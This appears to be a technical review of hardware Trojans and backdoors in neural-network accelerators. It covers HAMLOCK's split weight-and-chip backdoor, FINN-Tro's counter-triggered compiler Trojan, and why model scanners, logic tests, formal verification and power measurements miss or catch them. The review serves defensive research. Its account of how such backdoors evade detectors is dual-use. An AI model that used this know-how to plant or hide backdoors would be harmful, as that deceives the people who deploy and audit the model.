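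In another experiment, Li and colleagues tried to make a face recogniser mistake a stranger for a particular person only when the Trojan was active. In one version, the complete network made this mistake 44.4% of the time even with the Trojan inactive, compared with 70% for the malicious part alone. A tester would have needed photographs of that stranger to notice. The researchers left detection to future work.

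*HAMLOCK* makes a smaller change to the model. The attacker alters one or three neurons so that they react unusually strongly to a trigger, but the model still gives the right answer. In the chip, one circuit detects this reaction and another raises the logit of the attacker's chosen class. *HAMLOCK* appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

The researchers tested the attack on four image datasets. LeNet, a small early network, classified the MNIST digits, and two larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, classified images from CIFAR-10, a German traffic sign dataset and ImageNet. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square, chosen because detectors usually find this kind of patch easily in a software backdoor.

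With the Trojan present, models with one altered neuron gave the attacker's answer for 100% of triggered images on every dataset and network. Models with three altered neurons, spread across randomly chosen layers, did so for 93% to 100%. On clean hardware, the same models did so for at most 0.6%.

The alterations lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, by at most 1.8 percentage points on the three simpler datasets and 2.8 on ImageNet. In one of the two situations that *HAMLOCK* considers, a customer trains a model and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer. The customer could compare the device's accuracy with that of the original model, and a drop of 2.8 points would be noticeable on a large test set. The drop would not prove tampering, though, because rounding the weights to fit an accelerator can reduce accuracy by as much, as it did in *Evil from Within*.

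### Scanning the model file

For comparison, the HAMLOCK paper tests the same detectors on DFBA, an earlier backdoor stored entirely in a model's weights. It also adds two detectors to the four above. IBD-PSC scales some of a model's parameters and checks whether the model's answer for an input stays the same. BBCaL, like STRIP, needs only the model's inputs and answers.

| Detector | What the team tested for HAMLOCK | Result for HAMLOCK | Result for DFBA, in software |
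|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model alone | 0% of models detected | 0% of models detected |
| MNTD | Model alone | 0% of models detected | 0% of models detected |
| TED | Model alone | AUC 0.47–0.51 | AUC 0.89–0.99 |
| IBD-PSC | Model alone | AUC 0.47–0.50 | AUC 0.98–1.00 |
| STRIP | Model with the Trojan active | AUC 0.45–0.52 | AUC 0.48–0.63 |
| BBCaL | Model with the Trojan active | AUC 0.37–0.60 | AUC 0.40–0.50 |

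The tests with TED and IBD-PSC are better evidence that dividing the attack makes a difference than the zeros in the first two rows, because the detectors in those rows also missed the ordinary software backdoor. TED and IBD-PSC identified most images that carried DFBA's trigger but did no better than guessing on images that carried HAMLOCK's.

In a sense, this negative result is correct, because a triggered picture of a dog clusters with other pictures of dogs in every layer of HAMLOCK's model, and the model classifies it as a dog. Neural Cleanse therefore has no shortcut to reconstruct. MNTD, Xu and colleagues' detector, probably fails because the altered model's outputs are almost the same as a clean model's. The HAMLOCK paper instead explains the failure by describing MNTD as a search for statistical anomalies in the weights, but MNTD does not examine the weights.

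None of the six detectors looked directly for unusual weights. Reese and colleagues found that this kind of analysis works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with. The networks in *HAMLOCK* are small by current standards, but altering one neuron may still change the weights too little to be detected this way. A defender could also look for a neuron that has low activation on ordinary images but high activation on one pattern. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges that inspecting the first layer's neurons one by one might expose the simplest version of its attack, and for that reason introduces a version that uses three neurons in random layers. The paper does not test either version against such an inspection.

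Retraining the model did not reliably remove the hidden signal either. The team tried several methods that usually weaken backdoors, including fine-tuning (further training on clean data) and pruning (deleting neurons that seem unimportant). The one-neuron attack still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron attack succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. Even giving the defender examples of triggered images did not help much, because the model already classified them correctly and further training had no errors to fix.

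### Testing the finished device

Once the altered model runs on the altered chip, triggered images produce wrong answers, so a detector that uses only inputs and answers could in principle catch the attack. HAMLOCK tested STRIP and BBCaL in this situation. STRIP's AUC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52. BBCaL sometimes flagged more than half of the triggered images, but it flagged clean ones about as often. On ImageNet with VGG-16, for example, it flagged about 57% of triggered images and 59% of clean ones in the one-neuron tests.

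STRIP did surprisingly badly, given that Gao and colleagues designed it to detect a small patch that always produces the same class. One possible explanation is that blending fades the patch. The Trojan responds only when the altered neurons react strongly enough, so a faded patch may not activate it, and the predictions then vary as they would for a clean image. If so, a test that disturbed the rest of the image but left small regions intact might do better.

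The results are weak evidence about device testing in general. The team tried only two detectors, and both also did poorly against DFBA, where the best score was STRIP's 0.63 on ImageNet. They synthesised the Trojan's circuits but report no manufactured chip, so the "device" was most likely a simulation of the model and Trojan together. They ran MNTD on the model alone, although it needs only the model's outputs and could also have run on the assembled system. It would probably have failed on the full system too, unless one of its few inputs activated the Trojan.

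TED might work better on the assembled system than on the model file. The chip changes the answer only at the last step, so a triggered picture of a dog would stay close to other dog pictures in every layer and still be classified as a cat. The nearest cat picture would rank far down the input's list of neighbors throughout, which should make it an obvious outlier. HAMLOCK rules out tests that look inside the model once it is on the chip, on the grounds that verifying the weights on a returned device is practically impossible. That is a reasonable assumption for a buyer of a finished product. A company that commissions its own accelerator could ask for a way to read out the activations, but it would then have to trust the circuit that reports them.

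### The missing hardware test

*HAMLOCK* describes its Trojan as undetectable, but the researchers ran no hardware detection test. They argue that functional testing would almost never produce the internal state that activates the Trojan, and that side-channel analysis often needs special sensors on the chip. They also consider the circuit too small to distinguish from normal process variation. The claim is therefore based on estimates of the Trojan's size and power use, obtained by synthesising the circuits for a 45-nanometre process.

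The Trojan is the same size in all three accelerators. Its one-neuron version uses 0.0080 milliwatts and its three-neuron version uses 0.0237. The ResNet-18 accelerator uses 186.7 milliwatts and the LeNet one 51.6, so the Trojan adds at most 0.05% to either. But the VGG-16 accelerator uses only 0.70 milliwatts, so the Trojan adds 1.14% in the one-neuron version and 3.39% in the three-neuron version. It takes up at most 0.10% of the chip's area in all three accelerators.

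The team attribute the higher figures to the compact VGG-16 design, which reuses the same circuits for many calculations. This reuse explains the design's small area better than its low power. The LeNet accelerator is only 1.7 times as large as the VGG-16 one but uses 74 times as much power, so the estimates may assume different operating conditions. If the VGG-16 power estimate is too low, the Trojan's share of the power would be smaller than 3.39%.

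HAMLOCK did not measure how much power use varies between clean chips, so even an accurate percentage would not show whether a measurement could reveal the Trojan.

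## Is detection research really behind work on software backdoors?

Jin and colleagues claim that hardware Trojan detection research is behind in one line of a 35-page survey. In a list of limitations, they write that "there are fewer detection methods against hardware Trojans", and add in the same line that research on hardware attacks is lacking too. They suggest two future directions for hardware, detection from power consumption and anomaly detection, in no more than a few words each, and don't explain what the anomaly detector would monitor.

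They also don't say what they are comparing the number of methods with. From the context, they probably mean that there are fewer than for the other kinds of Trojan in the survey. They report no literature search or totals. It is unclear whether they mean Trojans in any chip or only in chips that run neural networks, and the answer depends heavily on which they mean.

### Counting the survey's own entries

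The survey's contents are consistent with the claim. Its comparison of attacks lists 29 works, four of which concern hardware. Its comparison of detection methods has 22 entries from 21 works, none of which looks for a hardware Trojan. If hardware had the same share of the detection works as of the attack works, about three of the 21 would deal with it.

Only three of the four hardware attacks are Trojans: *Hu-Fu*, Clements and Lao's altered neurons, and the memory controller Trojan by Zhao and colleagues. In the fourth, Liu and colleagues change the model's parameters by injecting faults into a running device, without altering the circuit's design.

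The survey's count of zero for detection is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the survey's named categories covers hardware. Jin and colleagues group detection methods by whether the defender examines the input data, the model or the outputs. A method that examined a chip would fall under "other", and all five works listed there examine a model.

Jin and colleagues also overlooked existing work. Lee and colleagues cite 13 papers in their section on Trojan attacks, all from 2019 to 2023, and only two of those are among Jin and colleagues' four. Lee and colleagues also cite four papers on defending accelerators against Trojans, published between 2020 and 2023. None of these appears in Jin and colleagues' comparisons, although their survey came out in August 2024 and cites other work from 2023. Anyone who took the survey as complete would wrongly conclude that nobody had tried to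 detect Trojans in accelerators.

There is also reason for caution about the number of software detectors, since a published method is not necessarily a good one. The survey gives no detection rate for five of the 22 entries and rates another "very poor". That method compared the weights of clean and tampered models and found no statistically significant difference between them.

### Easy to defend against, or hard to detect?

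Jin and colleagues rate defending against hardware Trojans as "easy" in one of their survey's tables. In the next table, they list "hard to detect" among the Trojans' advantages for an attacker, and they don't comment on the conflict.

Both ratings could be right if a defence can work without finding the Trojan. The second table also lists redundant devices from different "communities", presumably meaning different suppliers, as a way for users to avoid hardware Trojans. Someone who ran the same model on two suppliers' chips and compared the answers could notice a Trojan's effect without locating the circuit. However, they would have to buy two chips, and the survey cites no test of the idea.

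Only one of the 16 entries in the survey's comparison of defences concerns hardware. It is oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises which memory addresses a chip is using. Zhao and colleagues proposed it against their own Trojan, which relies on recognising the pattern of reads and writes. The table lists this defence as having low computing overhead and 100% success, but the text describes its memory overhead as huge and the defence as unrealistic for neural network accelerators.

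The survey's account of how these attacks work has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues say a hardware Trojan needs a corresponding Trojan in the software. If that were true, a good software detector might be enough to stop both. But they also describe the memory controller Trojan as working without any information about the model.

### Detection in chips of every kind

The claim is hard to defend for hardware Trojans in general, because research on them is older than most work on software backdoors. *Hardware Trojans* (2016) reviewed the field's first decade, sorting publications by topic and looking for neglected problems. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) names BadNets, from 2017, as one of the earliest techniques for planting a backdoor in a model. The earliest neural network Trojan that Jin and colleagues cite dates from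 2013.

Work on detecting Trojans in chips has continued steadily. Jain and colleagues show 17 works on a timeline of detection research from 2016 to 2020. The timeline undercounts the research even for those years because it covers only Trojans that a foundry inserts, not those that arrive in purchased circuit designs. *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* covers the stages before manufacture and describes a "significant corpus" of research over two decades.

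More recent papers give the same impression. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) write in *TROJAN-GUARD* that researchers have proposed many detectors based on graph neural networks, which can represent a circuit as a set of connected points. These detectors are only one family of methods. Papers on detection in chips generally continued to appear in 2026, including *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* in July and *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* in November.

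A total for the whole field is harder to find. Scinapse's *information about Hardware Trojan field*, an undated page in a literature database, lists 1,408 publications and 7,826 authors but doesn't explain how the database assigns papers to the topic. The publication total presumably includes work on attacks and prevention as well as detection. The two totals may not cover the same papers, because they work out to more than five different authors per paper, which is a lot for a field in which the same researchers publish repeatedly. The page is some evidence that the field is large, but it can't show how much of it is about detection.

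There is no firm total for software backdoors either. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the literature on attacks and defences "rapidly growing" in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. They sort attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the dataset, the model or the input at inference, with no category for hardware. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found enough defences for a systematic analysis, but they also found that researchers evaluate them so differently that the defences are hard to compare fairly.

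Software backdoor detection may be the larger field, particularly in recent years, but nobody has shown that it is, and the available counts aren't enough to tell.

One of Jin and colleagues' two proposals relies on power measurements, which chip researchers had been using to search for Trojans for years before 2024. Lee and colleagues cite work on side-channel detection from 2013 onwards, and Jain and colleagues describe a method that divides a circuit into segments so that a Trojan accounts for more of the measured power. Trying such measurements on an accelerator, however, was uncommon in 2024.

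### Detection in neural network accelerators

The early 2025 review by Lee and colleagues is a better guide to accelerators because it is entirely about hardware security. They write that there are "many methods" for detecting hardware Trojans in general, but say only that "some work" has considered accelerators.

The table below counts the works cited in the three surveys that have a usable list. Anyone with the surveys can repeat the count, but each survey's authors chose which papers to cite, so the numbers are not totals for each field.

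| Survey | Software backdoors | Trojans in chips generally | Trojans in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2021 | Outside its scope | 17 works on a timeline for 2016–2020 | None discussed |
| Jin and colleagues, August 2024 | 21 detection works | Outside its scope | No detection works, 1 defence |
| Lee and colleagues, early 2025 | Outside its scope | 9 works, including several reviews | 4 works on detection or defence |

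Even four is a generous count of the accelerator papers on detection. Two of them check the accelerator's results for errors. Another scrambles input images so that a trigger is less likely to work, which is prevention rather than detection. The last discusses the difficulties of finding and limiting Trojans in accelerators. Lee and colleagues may have meant to cite a fifth, because one of their references for this topic leads to a 2002 paper about reading data from memory, which is almost certainly a numbering mistake.

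The same review covers far more research on other threats to accelerators. Its section on protecting data in external memory cites 18 works specific to neural networks or their accelerators, on encryption, checksums and ways to disguise memory traffic. Researchers have therefore put considerable effort into defending these chips, but much less of it has gone into Trojans.

At least one paper has since taken up the power proposal. In 2026, Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi published a study in an IEEE journal on detecting Trojans in AI accelerators through power measurements. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* lists the study in its references.

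New attacks have also kept appearing. *HAMLOCK*, *FINN-Tro* and the language model attack by Amgain and colleagues all date from 2025 or 2026. *FINN-Tro* reports that its Trojan went unnoticed throughout the design process, but this means only that the standard design steps raised no alarm, which is much easier to achieve than evading a deliberate search for a Trojan. The paper leaves the evaluation of verification checkers as countermeasures to future work.

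### Do methods for other chips carry over?

An accelerator is a chip, so methods for detecting Trojans in other chips may also work on it, even though few papers study accelerators. A program that searches a list of gates for suspicious circuitry can process an accelerator's gates as easily as an encryption chip's. If such programs detected Trojans equally well in both, the small number of accelerator papers would hardly matter.

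Existing hardware Trojan detectors may not work well on accelerators. Thorat and colleagues report that earlier detectors based on graph neural networks perform poorly on larger designs because they were trained on smaller ones. Accelerators can be very large, and their parallel processing elements also make measurements harder to interpret.

Size alone may not prevent detection. Thorat and colleagues report that their detector found 92.30% of the Trojans in a dataset they built themselves, and that 98.66% of its alarms were correct. They present this as evidence that it works on large designs. But a custom dataset makes the result hard to compare with anyone else's, and a good score on large chips in general doesn't show that the detector would work on an accelerator.

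The general literature offers candidate methods for accelerators, and some may need no changes. Their detection rates on accelerators are unknown until someone tests them on one that contains a realistic Trojan.

### Competitions and shared test circuits

Papers are only one measure of effort. Another is whether anyone has paid for organised testing or built material that competing teams can share.

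IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran competitions on software backdoors through its TrojAI programme. Teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The results provide little information about Trojans in the chips that run those models.

Governments have also supported hardware research, so TrojAI is not evidence that they neglected it. The US National Science Foundation and the Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, both supported the survey by Jain and colleagues. A proper comparison would need the budgets for both kinds of research rather than a list of programmes.

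Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits that contain known Trojans, is the best-known shared resource for chips in general, and detection researchers use it widely. Jain and colleagues describe a team that used a laser to locate a Trojan's memory cells in a Trust-Hub circuit. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* cites a paper on using the collection to build machine learning detectors. A shared collection lets two teams try their methods on the same Trojan, which is necessary for measuring progress.

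Accelerators seem to lack an equivalent. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, a 2026 paper by Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, still lists which benchmarks and evaluation criteria accelerator security needs as an open question. The paper covers verification with AI tools, so the question is broader than Trojans. Its case study on Nvidia's open accelerator design doesn't involve a Trojan either. The researchers sent 31 requests to one module, which passed 30 of them to other parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. That is a possible weakness in a legitimate design, and finding it required no knowledge of what a Trojan might look like.

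Without common test circuits, each team that attacks an accelerator tends to choose its own network, chip design and Trojan. A detector that catches one team's Trojan might miss another's, and a count of papers would not show this.

### Which version of the claim holds

The claim holds for accelerators. The works that Jin and colleagues compare include 25 attacks that don't involve hardware and 21 detection methods, or about 1.2 attacks per method. Lee and colleagues cite 13 Trojan attacks and four defences, or more than three attacks per defence. Two of the 13 attacks target memory devices rather than accelerators, but the ratio is still almost three to one without them. Counting only the two defences that check an accelerator's results would make the imbalance greater. The exact ratios mean little because the two groups have different citation habits, but the difference is large and in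 the direction that Jin and colleagues claimed.

The claim has no comparable support for chips in general. Detecting Trojans in them is an old and active field, and no available count shows that it is smaller than its software counterpart. On this reading, Jin and colleagues are mainly proposing to try known techniques on a new kind of chip. That is a more modest task than inventing a field of research, and it can draw on existing results from other chips.

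## Can checks of the design find a Trojan before the chip is used?

Many methods developed for other chips examine the design files before the chip is made. Engineers already search these files for accidental errors, and they can use much of the same software to search for Trojans. There are four main kinds of check.

| Check | How it works | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation against a reference | Software imitates the circuit, and engineers compare its outputs with correct ones | RTL or netlist, and a trusted source of correct outputs |
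| Logic testing | Engineers choose inputs that should activate rarely used circuitry | Netlist, and the correct outputs for those inputs |
| Formal verification | Software tries to prove that a stated property holds for every input | RTL or netlist, and a precisely stated property |
| Learned analysis | A trained model looks for suspicious code or gates | RTL or netlist, and usually labelled examples of Trojans |

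A company that designs its own accelerator has most of what these checks require, but the buyer of a finished one does not.

### Simulation against a reference

Correct outputs can be hard to obtain. Huang (2024), in *Trojan Horse Detection for RISC-V Cores Using Cross-Auditing*, checked a processor core by running the same programs on a second core of the same type and comparing the results. The comparison exposed nearly every Trojan that the programs triggered.

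An accelerator's designers have an easier source of correct outputs, because they can run the trained model in software. But comparing the accelerator's outputs with the model's checks only the inputs they try. *FINN-Tro*, published in September 2026, describes a Trojan that passes such a comparison because the test is too short.

FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an accelerator for an FPGA. The attacker in this scenario can alter the compiler but has neither the customer's model nor the training data. The altered compiler adds the Trojan to the C++ code it generates for the last layer, and other software then converts that code into a circuit.

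The Trojan counts inferences and acts on the fifth. FINN's own check resets the circuit each time it runs, then compares the accelerator's output with a reference for a single input. The counter never reaches five, so the design passes.

The researchers built six versions of the Trojan and ran them on an FPGA board. Three acted on every fifth image, and the other three on the fifth image and all later ones. The payload added 255 to the logit of class 3, subtracted 255 from it, or swapped the logits of two classes. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

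| Payload | MNIST, every fifth image | MNIST, fifth image onwards | CIFAR-10, every fifth image | CIFAR-10, fifth image onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 92.96 | 92.96 | 84.19 | 84.19 |
| Raise class 3 | 76.20 | 10.12 | 69.80 | 10.00 |
| Swap two classes | 89.67 | 74.74 | 81.38 | 68.97 |
| Lower class 3 | 91.43 | 84.33 | 83.29 | 78.84 |

Accuracy fell by 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points. In the worst case, the accelerator classified every digit as a 3 from the fifth input onwards, which is correct for about one digit in ten. The smallest drop came from lowering the class 3 logit for every fifth photograph, which can cause an error only if the photograph belongs to class 3.

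A slightly longer test would have exposed these Trojans. Running five images in a row without a reset activates all six versions, and comparing the logits with the software model's would almost always reveal the change. Comparing only the predicted classes would be less reliable, since some payloads affect only certain classes.

However, the researchers fixed the count at five to make the experiment reproducible, and point out that an attacker could choose a larger number with negligible overhead. Suppose the Trojan waits for 2³² inferences, or about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 inferences a second, a tester would need about 50 days to reach it. The MNIST accelerator in the experiment processed 737,655 images a second and would reach it in just over an hour and a half, but the CIFAR-10 one would take 25 days. Simulating the circuit in software would take much longer. The Trojan has to act during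 the product's working life, which limits the count, but few companies can test for as long as an attacker might be willing to wait.

There may be easier ways to find this Trojan. It increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.71% in the MNIST accelerator and 2.50% in the CIFAR-10 one, which is large compared with most of the Trojans described earlier. An engineer could also compile the same model with a clean copy of FINN and compare the two sets of generated code. That would not work if the attacker had altered the public version that everyone downloads.

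### Logic testing

In logic testing, testers try to activate the trigger. A program searches the netlist for signals that rarely take a certain value, then computes inputs that force them to take it. A Trojan that depends on those signals may then activate and produce a wrong output.

Choosing inputs at random is a poor substitute. Suppose one random input in 2³² meets the trigger condition. A million independent tests then have a chance of about

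1,000,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.02%

of including such an input. A tester would need about three billion tests for an even chance.

Computed inputs can improve these odds greatly if the program finds the right signals. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that methods for activating rare events still have substantial overheads on large designs. If the trigger is a counter, no single input can activate it, so the tester has to supply enough inputs to reach the count.

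An accelerator gives testers one advantage, since they can choose the weights as well as the input and so could send a processing element values that no real model would produce. This might expose a Trojan that responds to a rare value, but it would not speed up one that waits for a counter.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined both kinds of trigger in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*. Their Trojans wait for a particular sequence of inputs and then for a set number of clock cycles. Simulating the accelerator with randomly chosen images for seven days did not activate them.

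### Proving properties of an accelerator

Formal verification uses proof instead of trial and error to check that a circuit always satisfies a given property. An engineer writes down the property, and software converts it and the circuit into a logic problem. The software then either proves that nothing can violate the property or finds a counterexample, which is a specific case that does. On a large circuit, it may run out of time or memory before doing either.

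Chen and colleagues used this method on a circuit that classified MNIST digits with 99.64% accuracy. They inserted five Trojans at the register-transfer level. Four replaced data entering the convolution circuit, and the fifth leaked the weights through the chip's output. To measure the damage, they activated each Trojan and ran 5,000 images through the circuit.

| Trojan | Accuracy once active |
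|---|---|
| Replaces one pixel input | 96.96% |
| Replaces five of nine pixel inputs | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel inputs | 11.4% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights | 99.64% |

They then used JasperGold, a commercial verification program, to check two properties. Data entering the convolution circuit must have come through the on-chip memory, and weights leaving the memory must pass through the convolution circuit before anything reaches the chip's output. The four Trojans that replace data violate the first property, and the leak violates the second.

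JasperGold found all five in an average of 0.3 seconds, using 300 KiB of memory. A week of simulation had found none, because it depended on a random image meeting the trigger condition by chance. The verification program searches for any condition under which data could take a forbidden route.

The reported figures don't include the engineers' time. Chen and colleagues wrote the properties by hand, along with others that specified the arithmetic in each part of the circuit. They also knew what their Trojans did, so they knew which routes to check. A design containing FINN-Tro's Trojan would probably satisfy both route properties, because the logits take their normal path and only their values change. To detect it, a defender would need a property that specified the last layer's arithmetic exactly.

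Such properties can take longer to check. In the master's thesis *Design and Detect a Hardware Trojan on Calculation Unit of Neural Network*, Kao (2019), who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, used JasperGold on a Trojan that altered neurons' values. Changing an average of 2.52% of the neurons in the sixth hidden layer made the network output the attacker's chosen digit 97.3% of the time. Verification found the malicious behaviour in 490 seconds, more than 1,600 times the 2021 paper's average. Eight minutes is still short, but this was another small MNIST classifier.

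In a follow-up journal article, *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), part of the same group, present six Trojans that add less than 1.5% overhead. Most either achieve an attack success rate above 98% or leak confidential data without causing functional errors. The researchers encode the leaked data in the accelerator's output to make it harder to notice. They discuss how to detect the Trojans with formal verification, and propose a risk assessment to help engineers decide which security properties to verify first.

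### Long counters and proofs

Some formal methods, like simulation, can miss a Trojan triggered by a long counter. Bounded model checking, for example, covers every possible input but only for a fixed number of clock cycles after a reset, so it misses a Trojan that activates later.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to avoid this for circuits whose answer to one input should not depend on earlier inputs. The method compares two copies of the design. Both receive the same inputs from a certain moment on, but the verification software can start each in a different state. If their outputs or internal signals can then differ, something left over from earlier operation is affecting the result.

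This method could detect a version of FINN-Tro's Trojan that fires on inference number 2³². The software could start the counter in the first copy one inference short of firing and the counter in the second copy at zero. Given the same image, only the first copy would add 255 to the class 3 logit. That mismatch is a counterexample, and the software can find it without running billions of inferences. The defender also doesn't need a trusted design or a list of correct outputs, because the software only compares the two copies with each other.

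Duque Antón and colleagues tried the method on encryption circuits from Trust-Hub and found all 28 Trojans they tested. The Trojans' triggers included specific input sequences and counts of encryptions, and their payloads ranged from flipping a bit to leaking a key through the chip's power use. Each property took one to three seconds to check. The comparison missed one Trojan because its payload had no connection to the circuit's inputs, but a search for signals that the proof had not covered found it.

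The method produced no false alarms on the clean AES designs and two on the RSA designs, which the researchers resolved. They left out three designs with simple combinational Trojans, in which the same input would trigger both copies at once and the outputs would still match.

Despite the title, the researchers did not test a neural network accelerator. An accelerator would be harder to check because it legitimately stores weights and partial results. If the software started the two copies with different weights, their answers would differ even without a Trojan. An engineer would have to require the weights to match while leaving any hidden counter free to differ. To do that, the engineer would need to know what every memory cell in the design is for.

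With that done, the method might suit some accelerator Trojans very well. For example, the Trojan in *Evil from Within* contains a memory for replacement weights. Two copies that received the same weights from outside could load different ones into their buffers, depending on what that memory held. The method could therefore reveal the Trojan even while its memory was empty.

### Language models and graph networks

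Writing good properties takes expertise, so researchers have trained models to recognise Trojans without them. *TrojanLoC* uses a language model trained on hardware code to turn each RTL module into a list of numbers that represents its content. A separate classifier then uses those numbers to predict whether the module contains a Trojan.

To get enough examples, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write four Trojans for each of about 4,000 clean designs. Their best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means finding every Trojan with no false alarms. The method also ranks individual lines by how suspicious they are, and the real Trojan lines consistently appeared in the top 3–5%.

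For comparison, simply asking GPT-4o whether a design contained a Trojan gave 94% accuracy, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model and a poor guide to what current models can do. TrojanSAINT, an older graph network, was correct for 80% of the designs it could process. About 80% of the dataset contains Trojans, so a program that always answered "Trojan" would do about as well as TrojanSAINT.

GPT-4.1 also generated all the Trojans. The researchers removed telltale comments and variable names, but the classifier may still have learned patterns specific to GPT-4.1's code as well as features that Trojans share. Each design in the dataset has only one top-level module. An accelerator connects many modules, and an attacker could put the trigger in one and the payload in another.

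Results for graph networks also have problems. Thorat and colleagues used 51 designs, and their test set contained nine with Trojans and two without. They reported a detection rate of 92.30%, which can't come from a single pass over that test set, because detecting eight of the nine designs with Trojans would give 88.9% and detecting all nine would give 100%. The figure may be an average of several runs.

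*An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* reports an average accuracy of 99.95% in classifying the gates of 21 Trust-Hub circuits, all with fewer than 10,000 gates. One of those circuits has 5,426 ordinary gates and 15 malicious ones, so labelling every gate as ordinary would be 99.7% accurate. The share of malicious gates found, 99.59%, is more informative. However, the researchers set aside only 15% of the data for testing, and the results table covers all 21 circuits, so the network had probably trained on some of them.

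*SALTY* (2025) tries to find Trojans in circuits unlike those in its training data. It combines a graph network with a second step that uses explanations of the network's decisions to remove false alarms.

Popryho and colleagues use no labelled examples. They convert the netlist into a uniform graph of AND gates and train a model on that one design to predict which gates connect to which. The program treats connections that the model rates as unlikely as suspicious and ranks every gate on that basis. Across 14 circuits, the average AUC was 0.84, and the top 10% of the list contained an average of 60% of the Trojan gates.

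Results varied widely around this average. In one circuit, inspecting the top 10% of gates found 10% of the Trojan gates, the same as random inspection would. In the largest design, which has 9.87 million gates, the top 10% contained 90% of the Trojan gates, but that is still nearly a million gates to inspect when the Trojan has only 171.

One result is encouraging for accelerators. In the standard test circuit c6288, a multiplier with a very regular structure, all the Trojan gates were in the top 10%. Popryho and colleagues argue that repeated structure makes unusual connections easier to recognise, and an accelerator consists largely of repeated multipliers. However, they did not test an accelerator, and their larger designs were processors, encryption circuits and communication controllers.

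The test circuits for the adaptive graph network don't include a neural network accelerator either, and *TrojanLoC* reports no test on one. The designs Thorat and colleagues name are processors and encryption circuits. The closest example, the language-model study of Nvidia's accelerator in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, did not look for Trojans.

### Changes made after the check

All of these checks examine design files. If a foundry employee later alters the masks, the company's RTL and netlist don't change, so repeating the checks would give the same clean results. Even a perfect proof would miss the alteration, because it covers the circuit in the file and the foundry has made a different one.

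The same problem exists between earlier steps, but it is easier to solve there. If an attacker has tampered with the synthesis software, a check of the RTL will miss the change, but the company still has the netlist. It can use equivalence checking, a form of formal verification, to confirm that the netlist does the same thing as the RTL. After a foundry makes an ASIC, the company has a chip, not a new file that it can compare with the earlier design in this way.

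Engineers can reuse their logic tests on that chip, but the tests are just as unlikely to activate a rare trigger. They would also have chosen the test inputs by analysing the original netlist, which contains none of the foundry's additions. Popryho and colleagues exclude layout changes from their method's scope and regard physical measurements of the finished chip as a complement to it.

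## Can measurements of a finished chip, such as its power use, reveal a Trojan?

A Trojan that a foundry adds does not appear in the customer's design files, but it uses power in the finished chip. A power measurement could therefore reveal it even if nobody knows or activates its trigger. The main obstacle is process variation, which can hide a small Trojan's power use.

### The power that a dormant Trojan uses

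Chips use power in two ways. Dynamic power is the cost of switching signals between 0 and 1, since each switch charges or discharges a wire and the gates attached to it. It is roughly

P = αCV²f

where C is the total capacitance of the wires and gates (how much charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the capacitance that charges up in an average clock cycle. Leakage power comes from the small current that flows through transistors even when they are off. It rises steeply with temperature but depends much less on what the chip is computing.

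A dormant Trojan draws leakage power like any other circuit. Its trigger usually draws some dynamic power too, because a counter switches with every event it counts and a pattern detector switches as data passes through it. The payload draws mostly leakage power until the trigger activates it.

An attacker can reduce both kinds of power use by disconnecting the Trojan from the power supply until it is needed. *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* (Jin and Sullivan, 2014) reports an experiment that did this with a transistor between the supply and the Trojan's logic. Chip designers use the same technique, called power gating, to save energy in idle parts of a chip. In the experiment, a signal from outside the chip turned the Trojan on. A real Trojan would normally need a trigger circuit that stayed powered, which a tester could still look for.

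### Comparing a chip with a golden one

In the traditional test, a tester puts a small resistor in a golden chip's supply line, gives the chip a fixed input and records the voltage across the resistor with an oscilloscope. This produces a trace, a graph of the current over time. The tester averages many traces of the same operation, repeats the process on several golden chips, and calculates the average trace across the chips and how much they vary around it. The tester then runs the same input on a suspect chip and rejects it if its trace is further from the golden average than clean chips' traces normally are.

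One way to get golden chips, which are chips known to be free of Trojans, is to measure a few production chips and then take them apart under a microscope. This destroys the chips, but their measurements can still serve as a reference for testing others. The method works only if some of the chips lack the Trojan or the microscope can reveal it. If the Trojan came from a purchased circuit block, every chip made from the design contains it, so comparing the chips with one another won't reveal it.

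How well the test works depends mainly on one ratio, the separation:

d = (power the Trojan adds) ÷ (spread between clean chips)

The spread here is the standard deviation. Suppose the power use of clean chips follows a bell curve, and the tester sets the limit halfway between the averages for clean and infected chips. The test then misclassifies about 2% of chips at a separation of 4, 16% at a separation of 2, and half at a separation of zero.

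As an illustration, take a Trojan that adds 0.05% to a chip's power, which is the upper figure for two of the three HAMLOCK accelerators. If clean chips have a spread of 5%, then

d = 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01

and the test misjudges 49.8% of chips. Even HAMLOCK's highest figure, 3.39%, would give a separation of only about 0.7 and an error rate of 37%.

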